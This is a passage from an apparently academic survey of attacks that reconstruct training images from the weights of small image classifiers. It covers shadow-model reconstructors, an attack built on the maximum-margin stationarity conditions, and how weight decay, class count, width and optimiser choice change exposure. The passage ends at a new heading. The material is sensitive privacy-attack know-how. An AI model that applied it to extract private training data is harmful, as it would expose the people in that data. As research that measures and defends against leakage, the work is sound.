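The reconstructor also depends on the network's *activation function*, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU, a very common choice, returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Mnemonist* (Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on small CIFAR10 classifiers with four layers of ten neurons. The attacker knew 10,000 training images and trained 40,000 shadow models. The experiment repeated the attack for 1,000 missing images and 20 sets of starting parameters.

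The reconstruction score is the sum of the mean squared and mean absolute pixel errors. When it is below about 0.15, a viewer can confidently match a reconstruction to its original. The score stayed near 0.03 with sigmoid activations but ranged from 0.05 to 0.29 with ReLU, depending on the starting parameters. Some image classes were harder to reconstruct than others under both activations, perhaps because a plane against a blue sky is simpler than a truck in a busy street.

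The difference comes from the way a neuron's weights change in training. Let h be the weighted sum at a first-layer neuron, a its output and R′(h) the slope of the activation function at h. One image x contributes

(∂L/∂a) · R′(h) · x

to the gradient for that neuron's weights. This is a scaled copy of the image. The sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero, so nearly every neuron's weights take in a copy. The ReLU's slope is zero whenever h is negative or zero, and the neuron's weights then take in nothing from that image. Which neurons are inactive varies with the image, the training step and the starting parameters. For unfavourable starting parameters, two images can leave their copies in quite different places, which makes the pattern hard for the reconstructor to learn.

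Shamsabadi and colleagues tried to repair the attack by finding the most informative neurons. They reset the incoming weights of randomly chosen neurons to their starting values, recorded how the reconstruction error changed, and fitted a linear regression to estimate each neuron's importance. They then trained a new reconstructor on only the informative neurons. This lowered the error by 12% to 20% in four test runs, but the error stayed above 0.15 in two of them. So ReLU makes the copies harder to find but does not keep them out of the parameters, and a developer should not treat it as a defence.

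### Doing without the known records

The largest advance since 2024 removes the informed adversary's defining assumption, that the attacker knows every training record but one. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, attack a classifier whose developer took a public network, replaced its last layer or layers, and trained only the new part on 10 to 40 private images. Their attacker knows the final parameters, the training procedure, the number of images and the general source of the data, but does not know any of the private images or the exact starting parameters.

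Because training the new part takes little time, the attacker can produce 2.56 million shadow models, each with its own random start and its own small training set. The reconstructor learns to return an image close to at least one of the training images. For MNIST and CIFAR10, the attacker also gives it the class to reconstruct. Training the reconstructor takes up to 72 hours on one consumer graphics card.

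ReLU is less of an obstacle here because, in the MNIST and CIFAR10 experiments, the new weights feed directly into the class scores, with no ReLU after them to block an update. The random initialization also matters less, because the developer draws the new weights from a narrow range around zero. Wider ranges weaken the attack, but a range wide enough to stop it completely also makes the classifier much less accurate.

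Maciazek and Allison also criticise how earlier studies measured success. An attacker could ignore the model and always submit the same typical image. If that image is close enough to 5% of all images to count as a match, it will match at least one of N training images with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 40% for N = 10 and 87% for N = 40. They therefore also measure how often a reconstruction matches a *different* training set drawn from the same source, and call this the false-positive rate. The definition by Cohen and colleagues is based on the same comparison.

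With the matching threshold set so that false positives occur 1% of the time, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Private images | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA (one person's face) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The number of images per class explains the steep fall. With 10 training images, each digit or object class has one image, and the face classifier has one photograph of the person it should recognise. As in model inversion, a good representative of such a class is close to the training image. With 40 images, each class has four, and the reconstructor tends to produce a generic picture that matches other training sets almost as well.

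The attack can work even if the attacker has no data from the same classes as the training set. A reconstructor trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, still matched a CIFAR-10 training image in 17.1% of attempts when there were ten training images, at a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Classifiers leaked about equally whether they were trained for one pass over the data or 512.

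## How can a classifier's final weights reveal its training images?

The attack of Haim and colleagues uses only the final weights of one network, without known training images or shadow models. It relies on a theorem about the solutions that gradient descent finds. If a network of the right kind trains for long enough, its weights approach a weighted sum in which each term depends on one training image. The attacker searches for images that make this sum match the network's weights.

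### Why only the direction of the weights settles

The theorem applies to *homogeneous* networks. A network Φ is homogeneous if there is a number L > 0 such that multiplying all its parameters by any positive number c multiplies every output by c^L:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x).

In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums), doubling all the weights doubles the signal once per layer. The output therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so L = 3. Adding biases to the first layer keeps the network homogeneous, because multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies both the biases and the weighted sums of pixels by c. In the second layer, the weighted sums grow by c² but the biases only by c, so adding biases there makes the network no longer homogeneous. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, also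 break homogeneity.

Suppose a homogeneous network already classifies every training image correctly. Scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, because it increases the magnitude of every output without changing its sign. Training therefore keeps increasing the weights, which never converge, but their direction can, and only the direction affects the classifications. Training *converges in direction* to θ̃ if θ/‖θ‖ approaches θ̃/‖θ̃‖, where ‖θ‖, the length of the parameter vector θ, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

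Many directions classify the training set correctly, but gradient-based training tends towards particular ones, a tendency called its *implicit bias*. The gradient of the logistic loss suggests which directions it favours. The gradient weights each example by 1/(1 + exp(yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ))), which is close to exp(−yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ)) when yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ), the label times the output, is large. If this product is 10 for one example and 15 for another, the first has about 150 times the weight of the second. If the outputs double, making the products 20 and 30, the first has about 22,000 times the weight. Late in training, almost all of each step therefore comes from the examples with the smallest product. This smallest value is the *margin*, and the examples that attain it are "on the margin".

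### The maximum-margin theorem

Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network increases its margin without improving the classifier. To compare directions fairly, one can require a margin of at least 1 and look for the shortest weights that achieve it:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the *maximum-margin problem*. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) connect it to training. Their combined theorem applies to a homogeneous ReLU network trained with the logistic loss by *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem assumes that the total loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69) at some time. A single misclassified example would contribute at least that much, so the network classifies every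 example correctly at that time. The loss then tends to zero, and the weights converge in direction to a point θ̃ that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the maximum-margin problem.

There are four conditions, which involve a multiplier λᵢ for each training example:

1. **Stationarity:** θ̃ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ̃; xᵢ). Here ∇Φ(θ̃; xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output for xᵢ, not of the loss. The weights are a weighted sum of these gradients, one per training example.
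2. **Primal feasibility:** yᵢΦ(θ̃; xᵢ) ≥ 1. The network classifies every example correctly, with at least the required margin.
3. **Dual feasibility:** λᵢ ≥ 0. Each example can pull the weights only towards its own label.
4. **Complementary slackness:** λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢΦ(θ̃; xᵢ) = 1. Examples beyond the margin drop out of the sum.

Informally, stationarity holds because the direction of the weights θ eventually settles. Further steps then lengthen θ without turning it, so they must point along θ. Each step is a sum of the terms yᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) with positive coefficients, so θ must be proportional to such a sum.

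A classifier with two weights and no hidden layer can be checked by hand. Its output is Φ(w; x) = ⟨w, x⟩, so ∇Φ is x. Let the training set be (2, 0) and (3, 3) with label +1, and (0, −1) with label −1. The constraints are 2w₁ ≥ 1, 3w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies them is w = (½, 1).

| Example | Label | Label × output | Multiplier | Contribution to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
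| (2, 0) | +1 | 1 | ¼ | (½, 0) |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (3, 3) | +1 | 4.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The point (3, 3) lies beyond the margin and contributes nothing to w. Moving it to (5, 4) would leave w unchanged, so no attacker could locate it from these weights. For the same reason, an attack based on stationarity can at best recover the training images on the margin.

The theorem combines results from two papers. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights keep returning to satisfies the KKT conditions, but they also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever without settling on one direction. Ji and Telgarsky proved that this cannot happen in networks made of the usual layers, because the direction travels only a finite distance. Neither paper guarantees the largest possible margin, since a nonlinear network can have many KKT points, but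 the attack needs only stationarity, which holds at all of them.

Unlike the training in the theorem, real training takes steps of finite size and eventually stops. Lyu and Li cover finite steps only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. They also show that gradient flow passes through approximate KKT points in finite time. But the norm of an L-layer network's weights grows roughly as the L-th root of the logarithm of training time, so doubling the norm for a three-layer network means raising the training time to its eighth power. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a network trained for a practical length of time is close enough to a KKT point for an attack to work.

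### Turning stationarity into an attack

The attacker knows θ and the architecture of the network. The unknowns in the stationarity equation are the images, their labels and their multipliers. Haim and colleagues start from m candidates made of random noise, give half of them the label +1 and half −1, and adjust the candidates and multipliers to minimise

‖θ − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + 5 Σ max(−λᵢ, 0) + P(x₁, …, x_m).

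The first term measures how far the sum is from the actual weights. The second penalises negative multipliers. The third, P, expresses the attacker's prior knowledge, which here is only that pixel values lie between −1 and 1. It is zero when every pixel is within that range and grows as pixels move outside it.

The attacker doesn't know how many of the n training images belong to each class. Because m is at least 2n, there are at least n candidates with each label, enough for any split between the classes. If the true images satisfy stationarity exactly, the whole expression can still reach zero despite the surplus candidates, because each of them can have a multiplier of zero or duplicate a true image and share its multiplier.

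The expression omits primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both refer to a margin of exactly 1. The trained network matches θ̃ at best in direction, and its margin is a different number that depends on the norm of its weights. Stationarity doesn't depend on this scale. If θ = cθ̃, every gradient is multiplied by c^(L−1), and scaling the multipliers by c^(2−L) restores the equation.

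ReLU makes it difficult to improve a candidate image by gradient descent. The first term contains the slope of the ReLU at each neuron, which is either 0 or 1, and the attacker needs to know how these slopes respond to small changes in the image. Because the slope is constant except where it jumps from 0 to 1, it gives no useful signal. Haim and colleagues replace this step with a steep sigmoid and leave the network's outputs unchanged.

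The attack has four settings to tune: the step size, the scale of the initial noise, the steepness of the sigmoid, and a small positive value that replaces zero in the penalty on multipliers so that more candidates contribute to the sum. A run takes 100,000 steps and about half an hour on one graphics card. Each main result uses 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, which take about 50 hours in total.

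### More equations than unknowns

Stationarity gives one equation per parameter, and each pixel of each training image is an unknown. The main CIFAR10 experiment uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and a training set of 500 images.

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 3,072 × 1,000 | 3,072,000 |
| First-layer biases | | 1,000 |
| Second-layer weights | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
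| Output weights | | 1,000 |
| **Parameters (equations)** | | **4,074,000** |
| **Pixel values in the training set** | 500 × 3,072 | **1,536,000** |

The 500 multipliers add little to the 1.54 million pixel values, so there are more than two and a half times as many equations as unknowns. The 1,000 candidates in the attack involve 3.07 million unknowns, still fewer than the number of equations. A network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer has 317,400 parameters, too few to determine all 500 images without further knowledge.

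Haim and colleagues offer this count as a reason to expect that the weights contain enough information, not as a proof. Some equations can repeat others. For example, x + y = 1, 2x + 2y = 2 and 3x + 3y = 3 are three equations in two unknowns, but they have infinitely many solutions.

The same can happen in a network. Consider one hidden layer without biases, and let w_j be the incoming weights of neuron j and a_j its outgoing weight. The part of the stationarity equation that concerns w_j is

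w_j = a_j Σ λᵢyᵢ R′(⟨w_j, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ,

where R′ is the slope of the activation function. If the activation is linear, the slope is 1 for every image. Every neuron then contains the same sum, Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, and a thousand neurons reveal no more about the images than one. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting*, prove this and show that squaring activations have a similar problem: the equations determine only the matrix Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which many different sets of images share. With cubes or higher powers, they prove that a wide enough network does determine the images on the margin, provided these are linearly independent and of equal length.

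ReLU networks are easier to attack than linear ones. The ReLU's slope is 1 for images that activate a neuron and 0 for the rest, so each neuron sums a different set of images, and comparing neurons can separate the images. If only one margin image activates a neuron, the neuron's weights contain a scaled copy of that image. But images that activate the same neurons remain hard to tell apart, and Refael and colleagues proved that the equations alone have infinitely many solutions. The known guarantees are for simpler settings, such as random-features models. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves approximate recovery for these models if they are wide enough.

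### What the attack recovered

Haim and colleagues first tried the attack on 20 points in the plane, placed on a circle with alternating labels. They trained a three-layer network to separate the two classes, then started the attack from 100 random candidates with no prior knowledge. It recovered all 20 points with slight noise. Some surplus candidates ended up elsewhere, but the researchers removed most of them by discarding candidates with small multipliers and merging near-duplicates, which an attacker could also do without knowing the true points.

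The image experiments used the network that tells CIFAR10 animals from vehicles and a second one that tells odd from even MNIST digits. Each was trained on 500 images for a million steps, with every step using all 500, and ended up classifying its whole training set correctly. Accuracy on new images was 88.0% for digits and 77.6% for CIFAR10, so both networks had also learned something general about the classes.

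The paper shows the best 45 reconstructions from each network, which closely resemble particular training images but are somewhat noisy. Haim and colleagues suggest that the noise may arise because the search is difficult or because the network had not fully reached a KKT point. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions (SSIM above about 0.4) were of images on or near the margin.

These pictures are better than an attacker could expect to produce, because the researchers used the training images to pick the best matches. For each training image, they also averaged the outputs that matched it almost as well as the best one. Averaging reduces noise, but an attacker who doesn't have the original can't choose which outputs to average this way.

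Simpler methods recovered much less from the same networks. Model inversion found only seven of the 20 points on the circle. On the image classifiers, it produced blurry or noisy class representatives, and 40,000 attempts with different starting points and settings mostly gave similar pictures. This is unsurprising because each of the two classes contains 250 varied images.

Haim and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could find training images just by looking at the first-layer weights. Each first-layer neuron has one weight per pixel, so its weights form an image. Among the 1,000 neurons of each network, no more than three or four resembled a training image. Most neurons respond to many images, and their weights contain a mixture of these images that the attack has to separate.

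Further experiments changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Change | Training images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different training-set sizes | 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 | Harder to reconstruct as the set grows |
| Biases in all hidden layers | 500 | Still high-quality reconstructions |
| Mini-batches of 50 images per step | 500 | Still recovers images on the margin |
| 10,000 training steps instead of a million | 500 | Very similar quality |
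| Standard starting weights | 10 and 50 | Lower quality, but some images still recognisable |

The network with biases in every hidden layer is not homogeneous, so the attack can succeed where the theorem does not apply. The attack also worked after a shorter training run, when the digit classifier still misclassified some of its training images. Haim and colleagues report that longer training improves reconstructions. Refael and colleagues later concluded the opposite, that networks trained for longer are less exposed, so the effect of training time remains unsettled.

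Reconstruction depends most on the network's starting weights. In the main experiments, the first layer began with random weights of standard deviation 0.0001, at least a hundred times smaller than usual for a layer of this size. Haim and colleagues found that these small weights greatly improved the reconstructions, and they suspect that the network reaches the direction of a KKT point sooner as a result. Starting small also removes random values that would otherwise remain in the final weights and don't come from any training image. With standard starting weights, they report results only for 10 and 50 images.

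All of these networks are small and fully connected, with two classes. Haim and colleagues found convolutional networks harder to attack, even though the theorem covers them. Buzaglo and colleagues later extended the method to more classes and other loss functions.

### Can other researchers repeat it?

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, call the attack "brittle" because they could not reliably reproduce its results without careful tuning and specially chosen starting weights. They also object that the tuning requires the training data, because an attacker can't tell which settings worked without comparing the outputs with the original images.

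Loo and colleagues judged more than 70% of the reconstructions outside the top few to be poor, so the best 45 are not typical of what the attack returns. This is still consistent with recovering dozens of good images from a training set of 500, and the theory predicts that the attack will miss images beyond the margin.

Their attack also uses the network's starting weights, and they ran it with the same settings every time. They compared it, on a network of similar width, with the two best sets of reconstructions that Haim and colleagues had released. Their attack was clearly better on MNIST for about the first 50 images, after which both attacks did poorly, but it was worse on CIFAR10. So with the right settings, the original attack can produce strong results even against a method that has more information.

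Loo and colleagues also argue that the attack requires a homogeneous network trained until the direction of its weights converges. The experiments with extra biases and only 10,000 training steps suggest that these requirements are less strict in practice. The objection about starting weights is stronger, since Haim and colleagues themselves got lower-quality reconstructions with standard starting weights, even on very small training sets.

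There is also direct evidence that the trained networks are not at a KKT point. When Loo and colleagues ran the attack, the squared length of the weights was about 333 before training and 377 afterwards. It would have grown many times over if the starting values had become negligible, so they clearly still make up a large part of the final weights.

The attack may still work because those leftovers are almost all outside the first layer, whose gradients contain scaled copies of the images. The three million first-layer weights start with a standard deviation of 0.0001 and contribute only about 0.03 to the starting squared length, so nearly all of the 333 must come from later layers. The final first-layer weights are therefore almost entirely a product of training. This would also explain why the attack works less well when the first layer starts at the usual scale.

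Shen and colleagues had similar difficulties in a more recent attempt to repeat the attack. Their results on 500 CIFAR10 images were "highly sensitive to hyperparameter choices", and a single run often gave only a few reasonable reconstructions. They tried to improve the search by occasionally splitting a candidate into two slightly different copies, each with half the original multiplier. The split follows a direction that lowers the attack's loss, which can free a stalled search. Many reconstructions improved, but overall visual quality on CIFAR10 remained limited.

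Their experiments also revealed a problem that better tuning alone may not solve. Without splitting, the loss fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse. The candidates were moving away from the training images while satisfying the equations more closely. An attacker sees only the loss, so they would not know when to stop.

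## How do labels, loss and architecture change what leaks?

The attack of Haim and colleagues covered binary classifiers trained with the logistic loss from unusually small initial weights. Buzaglo and colleagues relaxed all three restrictions and measured how ordinary design choices affect the number of images that can be recovered. As before, a training image counts as recovered if its best match among the attack's outputs has an SSIM above 0.4. Finding that match requires access to the training set.

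### More than two classes

A classifier for C classes computes a score for each class, s₁(x) to s_C(x), and picks the class with the highest score. Lyu and Li's theorem extends to such networks when they are trained with cross-entropy, the multiclass version of the logistic loss. The weights then converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to s_y(xᵢ) − s_j(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i and every wrong class j.

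Here y is the correct class of example i. Each image now has C − 1 constraints instead of one, and each constraint has its own multiplier:

θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢⱼ ∇[s_y(xᵢ) − s_j(xᵢ)].

Buzaglo and colleagues first minimised the difference between the two sides of this equation, as in the binary attack, but it failed to reconstruct images. With ten classes and 1,000 candidates, that search has to fit 9,000 multipliers. Most of them should be zero, because an image on the margin usually has only one closest rival class. The working version therefore keeps only the wrong class with the highest score:

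‖θ − Σ λᵢ ∇[s_y(xᵢ) − max s_j(xᵢ)]‖².

This leaves one multiplier per candidate. The search can still stall, as it does with two classes. In a CIFAR10 example from Shen and colleagues, one candidate's similarity to its training image kept falling until they split the candidate in two, and then the similarity rose steadily.

Buzaglo and colleagues then trained two networks of the same width on 500 CIFAR10 images each, one with two classes of 250 images and the other with ten classes of 50. The attack recovered 40 images from the two-class network and 101 from the ten-class network. In a further set of networks, also trained on 500 images each, ten classes gave more than six times as many good reconstructions as two. Using more classes increased the number of reconstructions in both experiments, but the size of the increase varied.

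They also held the number of images per class fixed. Adding classes then increased the number of recovered images, even though a larger training set would normally make the attack harder. A two-class network trained on 100 images yielded about as many good reconstructions as one trained on 500. They suggest that a network needs a certain number of margin images to determine its decision boundaries, and that extra images of the same classes mostly fall beyond the margin.

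The same idea could explain the effect of the number of classes. With ten classes, an image is on the margin if it is close enough to the boundary with any of the nine other classes, so more images should be on the margin. This is only an intuition, and the experiment doesn't separate the number of classes from the difficulty of the task. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly, compared with 77% for the two-class network, and a harder task also leaves more images near a boundary.

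### Weight decay makes the margin theorem unnecessary

Developers add *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a neural network's weights small, to improve accuracy on new data. It also gives the attacker an equation like stationarity, but its derivation is much shorter.

Let ℓ be any differentiable loss for a single example and κ the strength of the penalty. Training minimises

Σ ℓ(Φ(θ; xᵢ), yᵢ) + (κ/2)‖θ‖².

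Write ℓᵢ′ for the rate at which example i's loss changes with the network's output. When training reaches a stationary point, the total gradient is zero:

Σ ℓᵢ′ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) + κθ = 0.

Rearranging gives

θ = Σ λᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with λᵢ = −ℓᵢ′/κ.

The parameters are again a weighted sum of one gradient per training example. The derivation doesn't need the logistic loss, a homogeneous network or a correctly classified training set.

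For example, let the model have a single weight, Φ(w; x) = wx, with squared error, κ = 6 and the training points (1, 2) and (2, 1). The total loss is smallest at w = ½.

| Example | Prediction | Label | Multiplier | Contribution to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | ½ | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| x = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model fits the point (2, 1) exactly, so that point adds nothing to w, like an example beyond the margin in the original attack.

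The loss function determines how strongly each example's error counts:

| Loss | Multiplier | Examples with the largest multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2(y − Φ)/κ | Those with the largest errors |
| Error to the power 2.5 | 2.5·\|y − Φ\|^1.5/κ, with the sign of y − Φ | Those with the largest errors, even more strongly |
| Huber (squared for small errors, linear for large ones) | (y − Φ)/κ, up to a fixed limit | All those with errors past the limit, equally |
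| Logistic | y/(κ(1 + exp(yΦ))) | Those misclassified or barely correct |

Buzaglo and colleagues tested the first three losses on CIFAR10 by training networks to output +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The attacker minimises ‖θ − Σ λᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² while keeping pixel values in their permitted range. Because the multipliers can now have either sign, the candidates don't need labels, and the same objective works for all of these losses. The attack recovered large parts of the training sets, and the images with the highest loss were the easiest to reconstruct, as expected from the multipliers.

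### Which strengths of weight decay raise exposure?

Haim and colleagues got their best results from networks whose first layer started with tiny weights, which few developers would choose. Buzaglo and colleagues got no good reconstructions from networks with standard starting weights and no weight decay. Adding weight decay made the attack work. At some weight decay strengths, the attack recovered considerably more images than it did from networks with tiny starting weights and no weight decay.

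One reason is that weight decay removes the random starting values. Each training step multiplies the current weights by 1 − ηκ, where η is the step size, before adding the update from the data. After T steps, the fraction of the starting weights that remains is about exp(−ηκT). The two-class networks trained for a million steps with η = 0.01, which gives:

| Strength κ | Share of the starting weights left |
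|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% |

The result depends on the product of the penalty strength κ, the step size and the training time, so no single value of κ is dangerous for every network. The ten-class networks used a step size of 0.5, so a penalty 50 times weaker would remove their starting weights just as thoroughly.

Very weak decay has another drawback for the attacker. If training stops with a small leftover gradient g, the equation for θ is off by g/κ, which can be large when κ is tiny.

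Buzaglo and colleagues tried twelve strengths of weight decay, from 0.00001 to 0.3, on networks trained on 50 images from each of two classes. Only some of these strengths increased the number of good reconstructions, and at those strengths more training images lay on the margin. Up to 0.01, every network classified its whole training set correctly. At 0.1 and above, the networks misclassified 14% to 22% of their training images. The margin theorem does not cover networks with such errors, but the attack could still recover images from them.

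The test error was 21% or 22% at every strength up to 0.01 and rose to 27% at 0.3. A developer who compares only test error would therefore see almost no difference between networks trained at strengths up to 0.01, though they may leak very different amounts.

### Convolutional layers

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image instead of connecting every pixel to every neuron. Haim and colleagues couldn't reconstruct images from them, but Buzaglo and colleagues succeeded after training with weight decay. Their network had one convolutional layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, followed by a layer of 1,000 neurons and a single output. They trained it on 500 CIFAR10 images, with standard starting weights and κ = 0.001.

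A filter of this size has only 27 weights (3 × 3 pixels in three colours), so it can't contain a picture of 3,072 values. The attack has to combine information from many weights, most of them in the later layers.

The attack's success depended heavily on filter size. It recovered 19% to 31% of the training images with 5 × 5 filters, depending on the number of filters, and none with 21 × 21 filters. Exposure rose again as the filters approached the full 32 × 32 image, where a convolutional layer is effectively a fully connected one. Buzaglo and colleagues have no explanation for the drop at intermediate sizes. Those networks may contain less information about individual images, or the search may fail on them, so the drop is only weak evidence that large filters protect the data.

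### Wider networks and larger training sets

Buzaglo and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons each on 10 to 500 CIFAR10 images. The attack recovered more images when the network had more neurons per training image. With ten training images, it recovered all ten once each hidden layer had more than 10 neurons for the logistic loss, or more than 50 for squared error. With 500 images, it never recovered more than 8%, even from the widest networks. Tansley and colleagues, using an attack that has access to the starting weights, also found that reconstructions of 100 training examples improved with width.

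The largest training set in these experiments held 5,000 images, 50 from each CIFAR-100 class. The network had two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons and about 132 million parameters, more than eight times the 15.4 million pixel values in the training set. Most of the images were on or near the margin, which should have made them recoverable in principle, but only a few dozen, roughly 1% of the training set, reached an SSIM of 0.4.

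So far, this result shows only that a large network can leak a small part of a larger dataset. Buzaglo and colleagues see it as a sign that better attacks could recover many more images, which is possible but not yet shown. Two years later, *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the same equations for membership inference, still described the reconstruction attacks as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

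### The choice of optimiser

The experiments so far used plain gradient descent or its mini-batch version, SGD. Many developers use other optimisers, such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, or the newer Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and makes its updates about equally large in all directions. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) adapted the attack to Adam and Muon in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*

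In the margin theorem for gradient descent, the size of the weights is their ordinary length ‖θ‖. Similar theorems hold for idealised versions of other optimisers, with different measures of size. For Adam, the measure is the largest absolute value of any weight. The stationarity condition then depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, so the attacker loses most of the information in the weights' exact values. For Muon, the measure is the largest factor by which any layer's matrix can stretch a vector, and the condition still depends on detailed properties of every layer.

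Habani and colleagues trained networks on 500 images and averaged the SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions, without giving the attacker any prior knowledge of pixel values:

| Task | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR10, two classes | 0.229 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| CIFAR10, ten classes | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.534 |

Part of Muon's lead comes from faster training. Its networks reached a very low loss within 10,000 steps, compared with a million for SGD, and the two-class CIFAR10 network trained with SGD still hadn't settled on a final direction. When Habani and colleagues trained on only 100 images until the loss was below 10⁻⁸, and let the attacker use the permitted pixel range, Muon scored 0.698, SGD 0.623 and Adam 0.149.

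In the table, training with ten classes leaked more than training with two under SGD but not under Muon, which qualifies the finding about the number of classes. This doesn't contradict the counts of Buzaglo and colleagues, because an average over the best 30 images can't show how many others the attack recovered. But the comparison with Muon suggests that some of the difference under SGD comes from incomplete training.

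### Networks that ignore flips and rotations

When orientation carries no meaning in the data, a developer may build a *group-invariant* network, which gives the same output for an image and every version of it produced by a chosen group of transformations. One method is to run an ordinary network on all the versions and average the outputs.

Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, attacked networks of this kind. They tested left–right flips (two versions of each image), flips in both directions (four versions), and flips combined with quarter-turns (eight versions), but not shifts.

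If a network gives the same output for an image and its mirror image, the gradients with respect to the parameters are also the same, so the attacker can't tell from the equations which version the developer used. That alone would do little to protect privacy, since a mirrored photograph of a face still shows the person. Elbaz and colleagues therefore compared each reconstruction with all versions of the training images.

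The greater obstacle is that the search tends towards symmetric images. Elbaz and colleagues proved that if a candidate is symmetric at one step of gradient descent, it stays symmetric at every later step. For example, if the left half of a candidate mirrors the right half, the gradient has the same symmetry and can't break it. In their experiments, candidates that started as random noise drifted towards the average of all versions of a training image. For left–right flips, the result looks like a digit laid over its own mirror image. The theorem explains why candidates stay symmetric, but Elbaz and colleagues say it is unclear why they become symmetric. Larger symmetry groups and larger training sets made the results worse.

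Two changes to the attack were tested. The first, SAME-GD, regularly mixes the candidate with the asymmetric part of an earlier version, obtained by subtracting that version's average over all transformations. The second, a deep image prior, generates the candidates with an untrained convolutional network and adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. Such a network produces smooth, image-like patterns more readily than noise. The table shows the average DSSIM, where lower is better.

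| Data | Versions per image | Training images | Original attack | SAME-GD | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 50 | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| MNIST | 2 | 100 | 0.467 | 0.450 | 0.271 |
| MNIST | 8 | 50 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.314 |
| MNIST | 8 | 100 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.323 |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 50 | 0.346 | 0.369 | – |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 100 | 0.371 | 0.370 | – |

SAME-GD helped only slightly on digits and made the result worse in one of the two CIFAR10 tests. The deep image prior helped much more, but some of its gain may come from producing smooth strokes that resemble many digits. A comparison with digits outside the training set would show how much. An attack that fails on an invariant network might succeed with a better search, so invariance isn't a reliable defence.

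### Choices that developers make for other reasons

Developers rarely choose these settings with reconstruction in mind. Even *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) compared weight-decay strengths by their effect on test accuracy.

| Choice | Usual reason | Effect on exposure in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | The task requires them | Higher under gradient descent |
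| Weight decay | Better accuracy on new data | Higher at some strengths |
| Wider layers | More capacity | Higher |
| More training images | Better accuracy | A smaller share recovered |
| Intermediate filter sizes instead of small ones | To cover larger patterns | Lower, for unknown reasons |
| Invariance to flips and rotations | Orientation carries no meaning | Lower, but partly reversible on digits |
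| Muon instead of SGD | Faster training | Usually higher |
| Adam instead of SGD | Faster training | Lower against the attacks tested |

When a developer combines several choices, their effects may not be additive. For example, Adam's apparent advantage depends on a margin theorem specific to Adam. If the training loss includes a weight-decay penalty and Adam reaches a stationary point of that loss, the parameters satisfy the same weighted-sum equation as under gradient descent, and the advantage could disappear.

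## What does knowing the starting weights add?

The attack of Haim and colleagues searches for training images that fully account for a network's final weights, so any remainder of the starting weights interferes with the reconstruction. An attacker who knows the starting weights θ₀ can subtract them from the final weights θ and work only with the change, Δθ = θ − θ₀.

Loo and colleagues posted an attack based on this difference in February 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks and under some further assumptions, a perfect fit to Δθ recovers the entire training set. An attacker can use an earlier saved version of the model instead of the starting weights, and participants in federated learning regularly receive such versions.

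### Why very wide networks behave like kernel methods

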